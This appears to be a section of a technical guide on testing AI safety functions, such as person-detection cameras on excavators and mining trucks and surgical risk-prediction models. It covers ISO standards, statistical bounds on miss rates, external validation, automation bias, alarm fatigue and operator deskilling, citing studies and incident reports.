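| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 17757 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining | Published in 2019, confirmed in 2024 |
| ISO 6135 | SOTIF for earth-moving machinery | Committee draft, consultation dated May 2026 |
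| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI within safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect against AI | In development in three parts |

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining — Autonomous and semi-autonomous machine system safety* (2019) covers the machines and the systems that support them, such as software and site infrastructure. It excludes remote control, as well as automated features for a single function that are not part of an autonomous machine system. An automatic stop on an excavator with an operator in the cab is therefore probably outside its scope.

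The draft of ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality* would fill much of this gap, because it applies from the lowest level of automation up. The ISO 19014 series would still cover hardware and software faults. Like that series, the draft excludes cameras that only give warnings, and it also excludes machines that keep learning in use. A companion working draft, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery — Automation and Autonomy Verification Using Human Factors*, sets out methods for checking systems that replace or enhance an operator's performance.

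The draft TS 22440 would take the advice in TR 5469 further. Its first part contains requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the second part as guidance. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples, and comments on its committee draft closed in April 2026. Buyers can use the drafts to ask suppliers better questions, but a claim to comply with them means little while the text can still change.

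### From warnings to full autonomy

A warning leaves the operator free to judge the situation, but it works only if the operator notices it, understands it and acts in time. Alarms can also cause accidents. *Human factors* (2021), a mine safety bulletin from the New South Wales Resources Regulator, describes a water cart operator who was distracted by alarms and drove into the path of a haul truck.

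Automatic slowing gives everyone more time to react. If a haul truck takes one second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs about 42 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but only 13 metres from 20 km/h. If a slippery road halves its braking power, those distances grow to 73 and 21 metres. A false slowdown also disrupts work less than a false stop, so the threshold for slowing can be lower. An excavator could slow its swing when the AI detects a possible person and stop when the detection is clear, although even a slow bucket can crush someone against a wall.

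An automatic stop does not wait for the operator to react. It is most dependable when it keeps a stationary machine from moving, as Komatsu's does, because there is no momentum to overcome. Hard braking can make a haul truck skid, so it is often better to slow the truck early than to rely on a late stop.

The earlier figures give a rough comparison. Assume that the operator reacts in time to nine out of ten warnings, that the automatic stop always acts in time, and that the operator stays as alert as before:

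| Arrangement | People left unprotected per year |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 10 |
| Operator with warnings | 4.0 |
| Operator with automatic stop | 3.4 |
| Camera and automatic stop, no operator | 50 |

Full autonomy does worst here because no operator is there to spot the people the camera misses. Mines address this mainly by keeping people away from the driverless trucks. If access rules cut the number of entries from 1,000 a year to 20, the same camera would miss an average of one person a year. A street excavation cannot separate people and machines so completely, so the safety record of driverless mines is weak evidence that driverless excavators would be safe in towns.

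*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites an encouraging analysis of haul truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia. The incident rate fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced self-driving trucks. Because the analysis compares incidents over time at one mine, other changes may have contributed to the fall. Weather can also still cause accidents when trucks drive themselves. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* describes a collision in which one truck slid into the other with nobody nearby. A company spokesperson blamed the slippery road.

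Self-driving trucks in mines still share roads with vehicles that have drivers, and those drivers need to know where the trucks will go. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-time collision between a self-driving truck and a water cart. A controller had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way, and its driver did not realise that the truck would turn across his path. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries.

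A display in the water cart could show the truck's planned path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path when the vehicles collided. WorkSafe WA also listed poor control over changes to the mine's roads as a contributing cause. The most direct remedy is to keep a new route closed in the control system until staff have marked it on the ground and told drivers about it.

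## Testing the model on its own

A calculation about a camera that misses 1 person in 20 is reliable only if that miss rate is accurate. The rate has to come from a test in which the system gets inputs with known answers and nobody acts on its output. Such a test cannot show whether surgeons make better decisions or patients recover better, but it comes first because it is cheap and puts nobody at risk.

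### Fixing the version and the pass marks

The team first freezes the system, because results apply only to the version tested. They record the model's weights, the decision threshold, the software that prepares the inputs and, for the excavator, the camera and its mounting height.

The team then writes and dates a test plan before anyone looks at the test data. The plan defines what counts as one case, which cases the team may exclude, and what counts as success. On the excavator, an alert that flickers on for one frame in ten, or that comes after the bucket has passed, should probably not count as a detection.

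The plan must also set in advance how the team will average its results, because the method can change which model ranks first. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of averaging the scores of ten models that outline surgical instruments, including by frame, by operation and by phase of the operation. The model with the best average by frame lost first place in 80% of the other rankings. A developer who chose the method afterwards could pick the one that made their model look best.

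A pass mark should apply to the 95% upper bound, not to the measured rate. If the true miss rate were above this bound, a result as good as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time. In the earlier example, the stoma AI had to miss at most 29% of leaks to pass. If it missed 10 of 48, the measured rate would be 21%, but the upper bound would be about 33%, so it would fail. If it missed 20 of 100, the bound would be about 28%, and it would just pass.

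Reinke and colleagues also advise naming the failures that would rule out using a model, however good its average performance. For the excavator, one might be missing a standing adult within 2 metres in daylight, even once.

### Patients and sites the model has never seen

Test cases and training cases must come from different patients. Reinke and colleagues trained a model to outline instruments after splitting the frames at random, which put frames from the same patient in both the training and the test data. The model scored 0.74 on a scale of overlap from 0 to 1, but 0.55 on patients it had never seen. For the excavator camera, the team should split the data by site, because a detector can memorise a fence or a parked van as easily as a model can memorise a patient's anatomy.

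Separate patients from the same hospital still share its surgeons, scanners and record-keeping. External validation removes that overlap. For the stoma AI, it could go as follows:

1. A hospital that supplied no training data lists every patient over three years who fits the intended use.
2. Its staff work out from the charts who had a leak, using the written definition and without seeing the predictions.
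3. The team runs the frozen model on every patient and counts those for whom it gives no answer.
4. A statistician calculates the measures named in the plan, with their margins of error.
5. The team compares these patients with the training patients, which helps to explain any drop.

Many developers do not test their models on outside data. In *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe ten studies of AI that assesses early bowel tumours from endoscope images. Only two tested the AI on outside images. In one, by Zorron and colleagues, the AUC was 0.943 on internal images, but 0.845 and 0.903 on outside images taken under two kinds of light.

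The other, by Nakajima and colleagues, used data from two hospitals to develop the model and data from a third to test it. The test had only 44 cancers, 21 of them deep. The model found 17 of the deep ones (81%), but with so few cases its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 58% to 95%. Nearly half the cancers in the test were deep, so the model's positive predictive value, 85% here, would be lower in a clinic where deep cancers are less common.

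Similarly, none of the 13 studies of leak prediction that Tsokkou and colleagues reviewed met every criterion of PROBAST, a checklist for bias in studies of prediction models.

### Subgroups, calibration and damaged inputs

An overall score can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. Liu and colleagues describe a system by Tokunaga and colleagues that judges whether a bowel tumour can be removed through an endoscope or needs surgery. It was right for 90.3% of test images. But the choice is hardest for early cancers that have grown at least a millimetre into the layer beneath the bowel's lining, and for these it was right only 51.2% of the time, about as good as a coin toss. Tokunaga and colleagues also split their data by image rather than by patient, so even the 90.3% may be too high.

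The test plan should therefore list the subgroups in advance. For the stoma AI, they could include women, patients who have had radiotherapy and patients with very low tumours. For the camera, they could include crouching people and work in the rain.

To check calibration, the statistician groups patients by predicted risk and compares the number of leaks the model predicted with the number that occurred. With invented figures for 1,000 patients at an outside hospital:

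| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Leaks predicted | Leaks observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 400 | 3% | 12 | 14 |
| 5% to 15% | 400 | 9% | 36 | 34 |
| Over 15% | 200 | 26% | 52 | 32 |

The model's predictions are about right for the first 800 patients and much too high for the last 200. Lowering every risk by the same factor would correct the total but make the accurate predictions too low. The model instead needs a recalibration slope below 1. The error would not change the decision for a patient whose threshold for a stoma is 5%, because the predicted and real risks in the high-risk group are both well above that. But a patient with a threshold of 15% might accept a stoma at a predicted risk of 20% when the real risk was nearer 12%.

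Finally, the team damages the inputs on purpose. Engineers can blur or darken the excavator's footage, drop frames, or smear mud on the lens. For the stoma AI, they can delete a patient's weight or enter it in pounds. They make each fault worse in steps until the system fails, then check whether it signals a fault or gives a confident wrong answer. Even mild changes can affect performance. When Reinke and colleagues ran the same model on the same surgical video at different resolutions and frame rates, its scores varied noticeably.

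The most extreme test is to remove the picture, as Shin and colleagues did with *SurgCheck*. Reinke and colleagues asked models when something happened in a short surgical clip. The best model they tested came within five seconds of the right time in 43% of cases, while a model that received only the written question did so in 21%.

### The rule of three

Suppose a camera detects every person in a test. Its miss rate is probably not zero, and the rule of three gives an upper bound. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

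(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. Sixty clean trials support only a miss rate under 5%. Every miss makes the test longer:

| Misses | Upper bound | Trials needed to support a miss rate under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 1,050 |

The team has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it can keep adding trials until the result looks good enough, a bad system will pass too often.

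The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. To support a miss rate under 1% for each of five postures in each of four kinds of weather, the team needs 300 trials without a miss for each of the 20 combinations, or 6,000 in total. If the team can't run that many, it should first test the combinations where a miss is most likely and most dangerous.

### Targets too strict to test

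The rule also applies to hours of operation. With no dangerous failures in T hours, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T per hour. Performance level d requires a rate below one dangerous failure in a million hours, so supporting that claim takes about three million hours without one. Level e takes ten times as many. Ten test machines running 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years to reach three million hours. A fleet of 1,000 would need 18 months, but the software would have to stay unchanged throughout and someone would have to notice every failure.

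Manufacturers can't do this before sale, so they have to build the case from several kinds of evidence. The component calculations behind performance levels cover the stop circuit. To test the detector, engineers can stage encounters with people instead of waiting for them, because an hour with nobody near the machine shows little about whether the camera would detect someone.

The number of encounters needed depends on how often people enter the danger zone. At the earlier figure of 20 entries per eight-hour shift, or 2.5 an hour, keeping misses below one in a million hours would require a miss rate below 0.00004%. Showing that would take 7.5 million clean encounters. If barriers cut entries to one per 1,000 hours, a miss rate of 0.1% would be enough, and 3,000 clean encounters could support it. Fencing can therefore strengthen the safety argument more than years of extra testing, provided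 the contractor checks that people stay outside the fence.

A second, independent sensor also helps. Two sensors that each miss 1% of people would together miss 1 in 10,000. Running 300 trials of each sensor without a miss is far easier than running the 30,000 needed to show the combined rate directly. The team still has to test the sensors together in the worst conditions, to look for causes that would make both fail at once. If the evidence still falls short, the manufacturer should narrow the intended use or claim less for the system.

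### Why video frames are not independent

Counting each frame of a surgical video as a separate trial makes a small test look much larger than it is. A video recorded at 25 frames per second has 90,000 frames an hour, but they all share a patient, a surgeon and a camera. If the model misses a nerve in one frame because fat covers it, it will probably miss it in the next hundred.

The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give the same precision:

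effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of frames and m is the number from each operation. The within-operation correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike the results are for two frames from the same operation than for two from different operations. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if every frame in an operation gives the same result.

Take 100,000 frames from 20 operations, with a correlation of 0.1. Each operation supplies 5,000 frames, so the effective sample is

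100,000 / (1 + 4,999 × 0.1) ≈ 200.

If the model missed a nerve in 10% of frames, treating the frames as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but the real margin is about 4 points. Labelling another 100,000 frames from the same operations would hardly change this, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of operations divided by ρ, the correlation between frames from the same operation. Here that limit is 20/0.1, or 200. Adding 20 more operations would double it to 400.

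Excavator tests have the same problem. Suppose five volunteers each walk past the camera 200 times and it detects them every time. If the results for each volunteer's walks have a correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 encounters provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones. The upper bound on the miss rate is then about 3.3%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were independent.

The formula assumes that every operation supplies the same number of frames, and the team has to estimate ρ from its own data. Resampling avoids both problems. The statistician draws whole operations at random, then frames within them, recalculates the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the score varies. Reinke and colleagues compared this method with drawing frames alone. For outlining instruments in 2,231 frames from ten operations, the margin of error for overlap was 2.3 times as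 wide, as if the test had only about 420 independent frames. For recognising an instrument, its action and its target together, in 3,946 frames from 45 operations, the margin for the main score was 13.3 times as wide. Rare combinations may explain part of this larger difference, since a random draw of operations can leave them out.

### How surgical AI papers report their tests

Reinke and colleagues first released their review in November 2025 and have since revised it. They searched the literature and surveyed 92 experts in six rounds, with feedback between rounds, to agree on a list of 18 common faults in testing surgical video AI. Between 46% and 70% of the experts took part in each round, and most worked in Europe.

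The researchers then looked for these faults in all 46 relevant deep learning papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on computing for medical images and surgery. Two people screened each paper and a third settled disagreements. The median test set had 22 videos, and the smallest had two. Only one paper gave confidence intervals. Of the papers whose data were grouped, such as frames within patients, 5% accounted for the grouping. Four in five papers did not compare their scores with a reference point such as human performance or a clinical threshold.

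One person later screened 89 papers from the 2025 meeting and found little improvement. The share of papers that left it unclear whether the developers had kept the test data untouched rose from 37% to 74%.

These are research papers, many of them about new methods, so the figures do not describe how manufacturers test products for sale. They are still a reason for a hospital to check how researchers obtained a published score before treating it as evidence of safety. The averages in such papers can also hide much worse performance on some frames. When the researchers looked only at frames in which instruments crossed, the typical overlap score of seven models fell by 0.34, and one model's fell by 0.52.

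### Dummies, marked positions and weather

Testers check excavator cameras with dummies, or with real people around a machine that cannot move, because sending people behind a moving machine would be too dangerous. The main standard for detection systems on earth-moving machines is ISO 16001 (ISO, 2017), which ISO has since confirmed as current. Under this standard, testers use a person or a standard object to find the edge of the system's detection zone. The 2017 edition added a procedure for cameras that recognise human shapes.

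ISO allows at most 300 milliseconds for detection. An excavator swinging at 60 degrees a second turns 18 degrees in that time, so a bucket 8 metres from the centre of rotation moves about 2.5 metres. The general requirements set no limit on false alarms, stating only that manufacturers should minimise them.

Balfour Beatty set out a more detailed test in 2024. Testers mark one-metre squares on the ground around the machine and record where the camera detects a person. They repeat this for six colours of clothing in each of seven positions, including crouching, kneeling, and having the upper or lower body hidden, which makes 42 rounds. Even if the camera detected the person in a given square all 42 times, that would only support a claim that the miss rate there is below about 7%. Testers note the weather but do not have to vary it, and Balfour Beatty's example test took place on a warm, sunny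 August morning.

In the 2026 edition, Balfour Beatty requires suppliers to show "detection accuracy above 95%" and to pass a separate test of difficult cases, developed with the vehicle-testing company MIRA. The published text does not define accuracy, although the MIRA criteria, available on request, may define it. If accuracy means the share of all outputs that are correct, a camera that never gave an alert could exceed 95%, provided that fewer than 5% of its outputs should have been alerts.

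Indoor halls let testers repeat the same weather exactly. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) tested car radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, on a pedestrian dummy in artificial rain of up to 98 mm an hour and fog that cut visibility to 6 metres. It also recorded each condition without the dummy, which shows whether the sensors mistake the weather for a person.

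An indoor test hall cannot easily reproduce combinations of outdoor conditions, such as low sun shining through mist onto a dirty lens. Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues (2021) therefore built an outdoor test stand on a German farm, which they describe in *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*. The stand moves sensors at up to 2 metres per second and a child-sized dummy at up to 2.3. They dressed the dummy in black cotton that reflects less than 2% of near-infrared light, because the original clothing, made for testing cars, reflected 40% to 60% and was too easy for some sensors to detect.

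The stand runs every three hours, day and night, and also when rain or fog arrives. *REDA* (Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 6,000 measurements for each of 15 sensor systems over 250 days, with detailed results for one laser scanner. When fog cut visibility below 200 metres, the scanner registered detections well outside its set zone, apparently because it was also detecting the fog. On an excavator, these detections would be false alarms. The 6,000 measurements cover a wide range of weather, but they all come from one place and one type of dummy, so they provide far less evidence than 6,000 independent encounters on building sites would.

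Dummies suit some sensors better than others. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a test for a park-cleaning robot uses a cloth-covered cylinder, 50 cm high and 30 cm wide, to represent a squatting person. That may be realistic enough for a bumper or laser scanner. An AI camera that has learned to recognise heads and limbs could ignore the cylinder and still detect real people, or detect a lifelike dummy and miss a real worker bent double under a pipe. Before relying on a dummy, testers should check it against volunteers beside a switched-off machine.

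Tests with set positions also leave out much of what makes detection difficult on a work site. The camera is usually clean and correctly mounted, the person is alone, and the machine may be standing still. Few tests include workers carrying sheets of plywood, groups in which one person hides another, or a lens dirtied by six hours of digging. A contractor can fill some of these gaps by recording ordinary work and having people label the footage. The labeled footage can also be used to measure false alarms per hour, which isn't possible when every trial includes a dummy.

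### Common faults and how to spot them

A reader can find many faults from a test report alone:

| Fault | Sign in the report |
|---|---|
| The tested version is not the one on sale | No version number, or results that predate the latest update |
| The team chose the threshold or averaging method after seeing the results | No dated plan, and an oddly exact threshold such as 0.37 |
| The same patients or sites appear in training and test data | The report describes a random split of images and does not mention patients or sites |
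| The "independent" test data come from the developer's own hospital or yard | One location for the whole study |
| Frames count as separate trials | A tiny margin of error, with few operations or no number of operations |
| Too few trials | "100% detection" without the number of trials |
| An average hides a weak group | One overall score, with no results by posture, light or type of patient |
| The test has far more positive cases than real use | About half the cases are positive, and the report quotes a predictive value |
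| The team removed difficult cases | Exclusions for "poor image quality" without a count |
| Accuracy conceals missed cases | No sensitivity, and no comparison with always giving the most common answer |
| Nobody checked the predicted risks | An AUC but no calibration results, although users see percentages |
| The test covered only easy conditions | Every trial took place in dry daylight, with a standing person in a bright vest |

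## Testing and training surgeons and operators with the AI

A model that passes its own tests can still lead to bad decisions if surgeons follow it when it is wrong, or if operators stop responding to it. The next tests therefore measure what people decide when they use the system. They use simulations or past cases, so a wrong decision hurts nobody.

### Why neither result predicts the combination

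Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 200 past scans show a leak. The doctor is right about 150 of them (75%) and the AI about 170 (85%). The doctor then sees the AI's answers and may change their own. The table follows two doctors who start with identical answers. One nearly always follows the AI, and the other nearly always ignores it:

| First answers | Scans | Right in the end, doctor who follows | Right in the end, doctor who ignores |
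|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Only the AI right | 35 | 32 | 4 |
| Only the doctor right | 15 | 2 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 169 (84.5%) | 153 (76.5%) |

A doctor who always chose correctly between the two answers would get 185 scans right, and one who always chose wrongly would get 135. Combined accuracy could therefore range from 67.5% to 92.5%, depending on which answers the doctor chooses for the 50 scans where the two disagree.

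The doctor who follows the AI has the higher total here, but would do worse at a hospital where the AI did worse. The totals don't show this, so testers should also report how often people abandon a correct answer after wrong advice (13 of 15 times, or 87%, for this doctor) and how often they keep a wrong answer despite correct advice (31 of 35 times, or 89%, for the other).

Doctors in a 2024 trial gained little from access to an AI that outperformed them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

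An excavator operator has no time to record an answer before the AI gives one. Testers can instead run the same simulated encounters with the camera system on and off, and include some in which the system fails to detect a person.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Checking takes effort, and when a system is usually right, the effort seldom changes the decision. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is a particular problem for the stoma AI because a leak appears days after the surgeon decides. Fear of blame can add to the bias. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that a doctor may find it safer to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it.

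*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, measured the effect of wrong AI advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

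Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8 to 20. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the unadjusted gap would average about 23 points on the cases with errors.

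The training clearly did not fully protect these doctors from flawed AI advice. But every participant had taken it, so we cannot tell from the trial whether it reduced the harm. We also cannot tell whether flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked without AI. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. They were less accurate with incorrect AI advice than without AI.

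Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
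|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops reflect both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate how much the wrong suggestions hurt performance. Even so, a hospital cannot assume that a senior surgeon will catch the stoma AI's errors.

### Ignoring good advice

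People also reject advice that would have helped them, perhaps because they have seen the system make an obvious mistake, trust their own judgement more, or find the display irritating. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied doctors in Norway who examine the bowel with a camera. An AI that marks possible polyps (growths on the bowel lining) helped inexperienced doctors find more polyps but made no clear difference for experienced ones. The researchers suggest that experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the software. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Experienced doctors may also have had less to gain from the AI.

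An override can be correct, however. Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues, in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, published in July 2026, simulated the meetings at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists plan a patient's treatment. Four hospitals in Denmark and Norway each held four meetings and discussed six real past patients at each. The meetings used four levels of one decision tool:

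1. the usual written notes;
2. the notes plus a risk group from AID-SURG, which here predicts the chance of dying within a year of surgery;
3. a structured display of the patient's data, called MDT+;
4. the display and the risk group together.

The 28 clinicians made 96 decisions. They placed patients in the risk groups in roughly the same proportions as the model, with 29% in the highest group compared with the model's 33%, but they disagreed more about individual patients. By a count of the published case list, the teams chose a different group from the model in 19 decisions, 12 of the 48 made with the model's answer shown and 7 of the 48 made without it. The difference may be chance, but it gives no sign that the teams were copying the model.

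One patient had a bleeding bowel tumour and needed repeated transfusions. The model put her in the highest-risk group, partly because of her anaemia and poor physical condition, and many of the team began to doubt whether to operate. Then one surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of the team changed their view, because removing the tumour would stop the bleeding that made her high-risk. The model had predicted her chance of dying after surgery but had not estimated whether she would do better without it.

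The clinicians liked the tool, and two-thirds of those who answered the questionnaire preferred the display and model together. But several feared they would question the model less once they used it every day, and a few simulated meetings could not test this. The volunteers were probably keener than their colleagues, and one of the researchers part-owns the company that sells MDT+. The study did not establish in which of the 19 disagreements the clinicians were right. A hospital running its own simulation should include cases with known errors so it can tell a good override from neglect.

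### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a loss of response to warnings after too many of them. It has at least two causes: habituation, where people react less to a repeated sound even if it is always justified, and distrust, which builds when alarms turn out to be false. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* found 27 methods of measuring alarm fatigue, 16 of them questionnaires or scales. For an excavator, the most useful measures are the operator's reaction time and the share of real alarms that they act on in time.

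*Measuring Habituation to Auditory Warnings Using Behavioral and Physiological Data* (2024) describes a simulation of construction equipment in which participants pressed a brake pedal whenever they heard a warning. Their reactions slowed as the warnings repeated. Tiredness may account for part of this, but distrust is an unlikely explanation because the task was to brake at every warning. On a real machine, a half-second delay would let the bucket travel about another 4 metres at the swing speed used in the earlier examples.

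A different sound may help with habituation. *Effectiveness of alarm sounds in preventing operator habituation to auditory warnings* (2024) tested 21 people in a driving simulation with an ordinary tone, a sound suggesting danger, their own name, or the danger sound and their name together. It recommended using the person's name. A name would do little about distrust, because an operator who hears it before every false alarm will soon learn to ignore it too.

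Zhou and Xu (2025), in *Examining Factors of Human-AI Trust*, tested how false alarms affect trust among 24 students who operated a toy tower crane. A tablet beside them sounded six alarms in each of three runs and showed whether anyone was under the hook. One-third of the alarms were false for half the students, and two-thirds were false for the other half. (This share is one minus the positive predictive value, not the false alarm rate.) The students with fewer false alarms rated their trust at 7.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.1 for the others. But the students had to check the screen at every alarm, so the experiment could not show whether lower trust would have made them ignore a real one.

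Results from a working site in Shanghai are more encouraging. *A field experiment of workers' responses to proximity warnings* covers 72 workers, who generally responded actively to the 5,391 warnings they received about fixed hazards over 17 working days. But these workers were on foot and could move away from the hazard, whereas an excavator operator has to interrupt a job to protect someone else. Seventeen days may also be too short for fatigue to develop fully.

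Some operators go further and switch the warnings off. The American equipment makers' association reports in *Winning the Safety Play* (Gavin, 2026) that people on working sites frequently bypass or override safety systems, particularly under pressure to produce. A contractor should log each time someone mutes the camera's warnings and ask why, because the reason may be a badly set detection zone.

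### Loss of skill

A person who leaves part of a task to an AI gets less practice at that part. An endoscopist may learn to wait for the AI to draw a box around a suspected polyp instead of searching the whole bowel wall, and an excavator operator may check the mirrors less often. To detect a loss of skill, testers need to measure unaided performance before the person starts using the AI and again later, because results with the AI switched on can hide the loss.

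*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most discussed evidence. It covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others, as part of a randomised trial. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5.

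There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused all of this:

- The number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, after Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that the workload could have lowered detection.
- The patients changed. Those examined later were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, though more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything.
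- The centres with the highest starting rates fell the most. An unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever else changes.
- The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The results with AI add to the doubt, because doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced. Something that affected every examination, such as the workload or the mix of patients, could have lowered both figures. Budzyń and colleagues offer another reading, that some of the apparent benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials may have come from doctors doing worse on the days without it. In those trials, the share of examinations that found an adenoma was about 8 percentage points higher with AI.

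Pedersen and colleagues used a different design. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

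The change from before to after was not statistically significant in either group. The Polish doctors had alternated between days with and without AI, so they may have kept expecting its help. If so, the loss could come from a habit that fades once the AI is gone. But the Norwegian result does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over many months could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

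Learning with AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in the examinations they later performed, though the study included only six doctors.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, argues that shifting attention to other parts of the task is not harmful in itself but becomes dangerous when nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. It recommends auditing performance with and without AI separately. This audit will be imprecise for individual doctors. At a detection rate of 28%, 100 examinations give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so a drop of 6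 points in one doctor's results could easily be chance. A hospital has to pool results from several doctors or wait for more examinations.

### When and how to show the advice

The evidence is mixed on whether asking for a person's own judgement first protects it from the AI's influence. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards. In both groups, the AI then listed where its analysis and the physician's agreed and differed, and commented on each diagnosis.

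| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians' judgement first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians' judgement | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. This advantage depends on the AI being good. The trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. Even in this favourable setting, after physicians in the judgement-first group saw the advice, their scores for these decisions fell in 12 cases and rose in 52. The 75% came from that group's first answers, so some of their improvement may be due to looking at each case twice.

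The physician's answers also influenced the AI. When it received them first, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. The software should complete its own analysis before it receives the physician's, because a second opinion that repeats the first provides little protection. The stoma AI avoids this problem if the surgeon's opinion is not one of its inputs. Asking the surgeon to record a risk estimate before seeing the AI's is still sensible, because it takes seconds, keeps the surgeon in practice, and lets the hospital measure how often the AI's advice changes a decision for the worse.

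Everett and colleagues credit their structured comparison for the improvement, because the 2024 trial used the same cases and scoring with an ordinary chatbot and found almost no improvement. The AI alone scored about as well in both studies. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing different physicians in separate studies.

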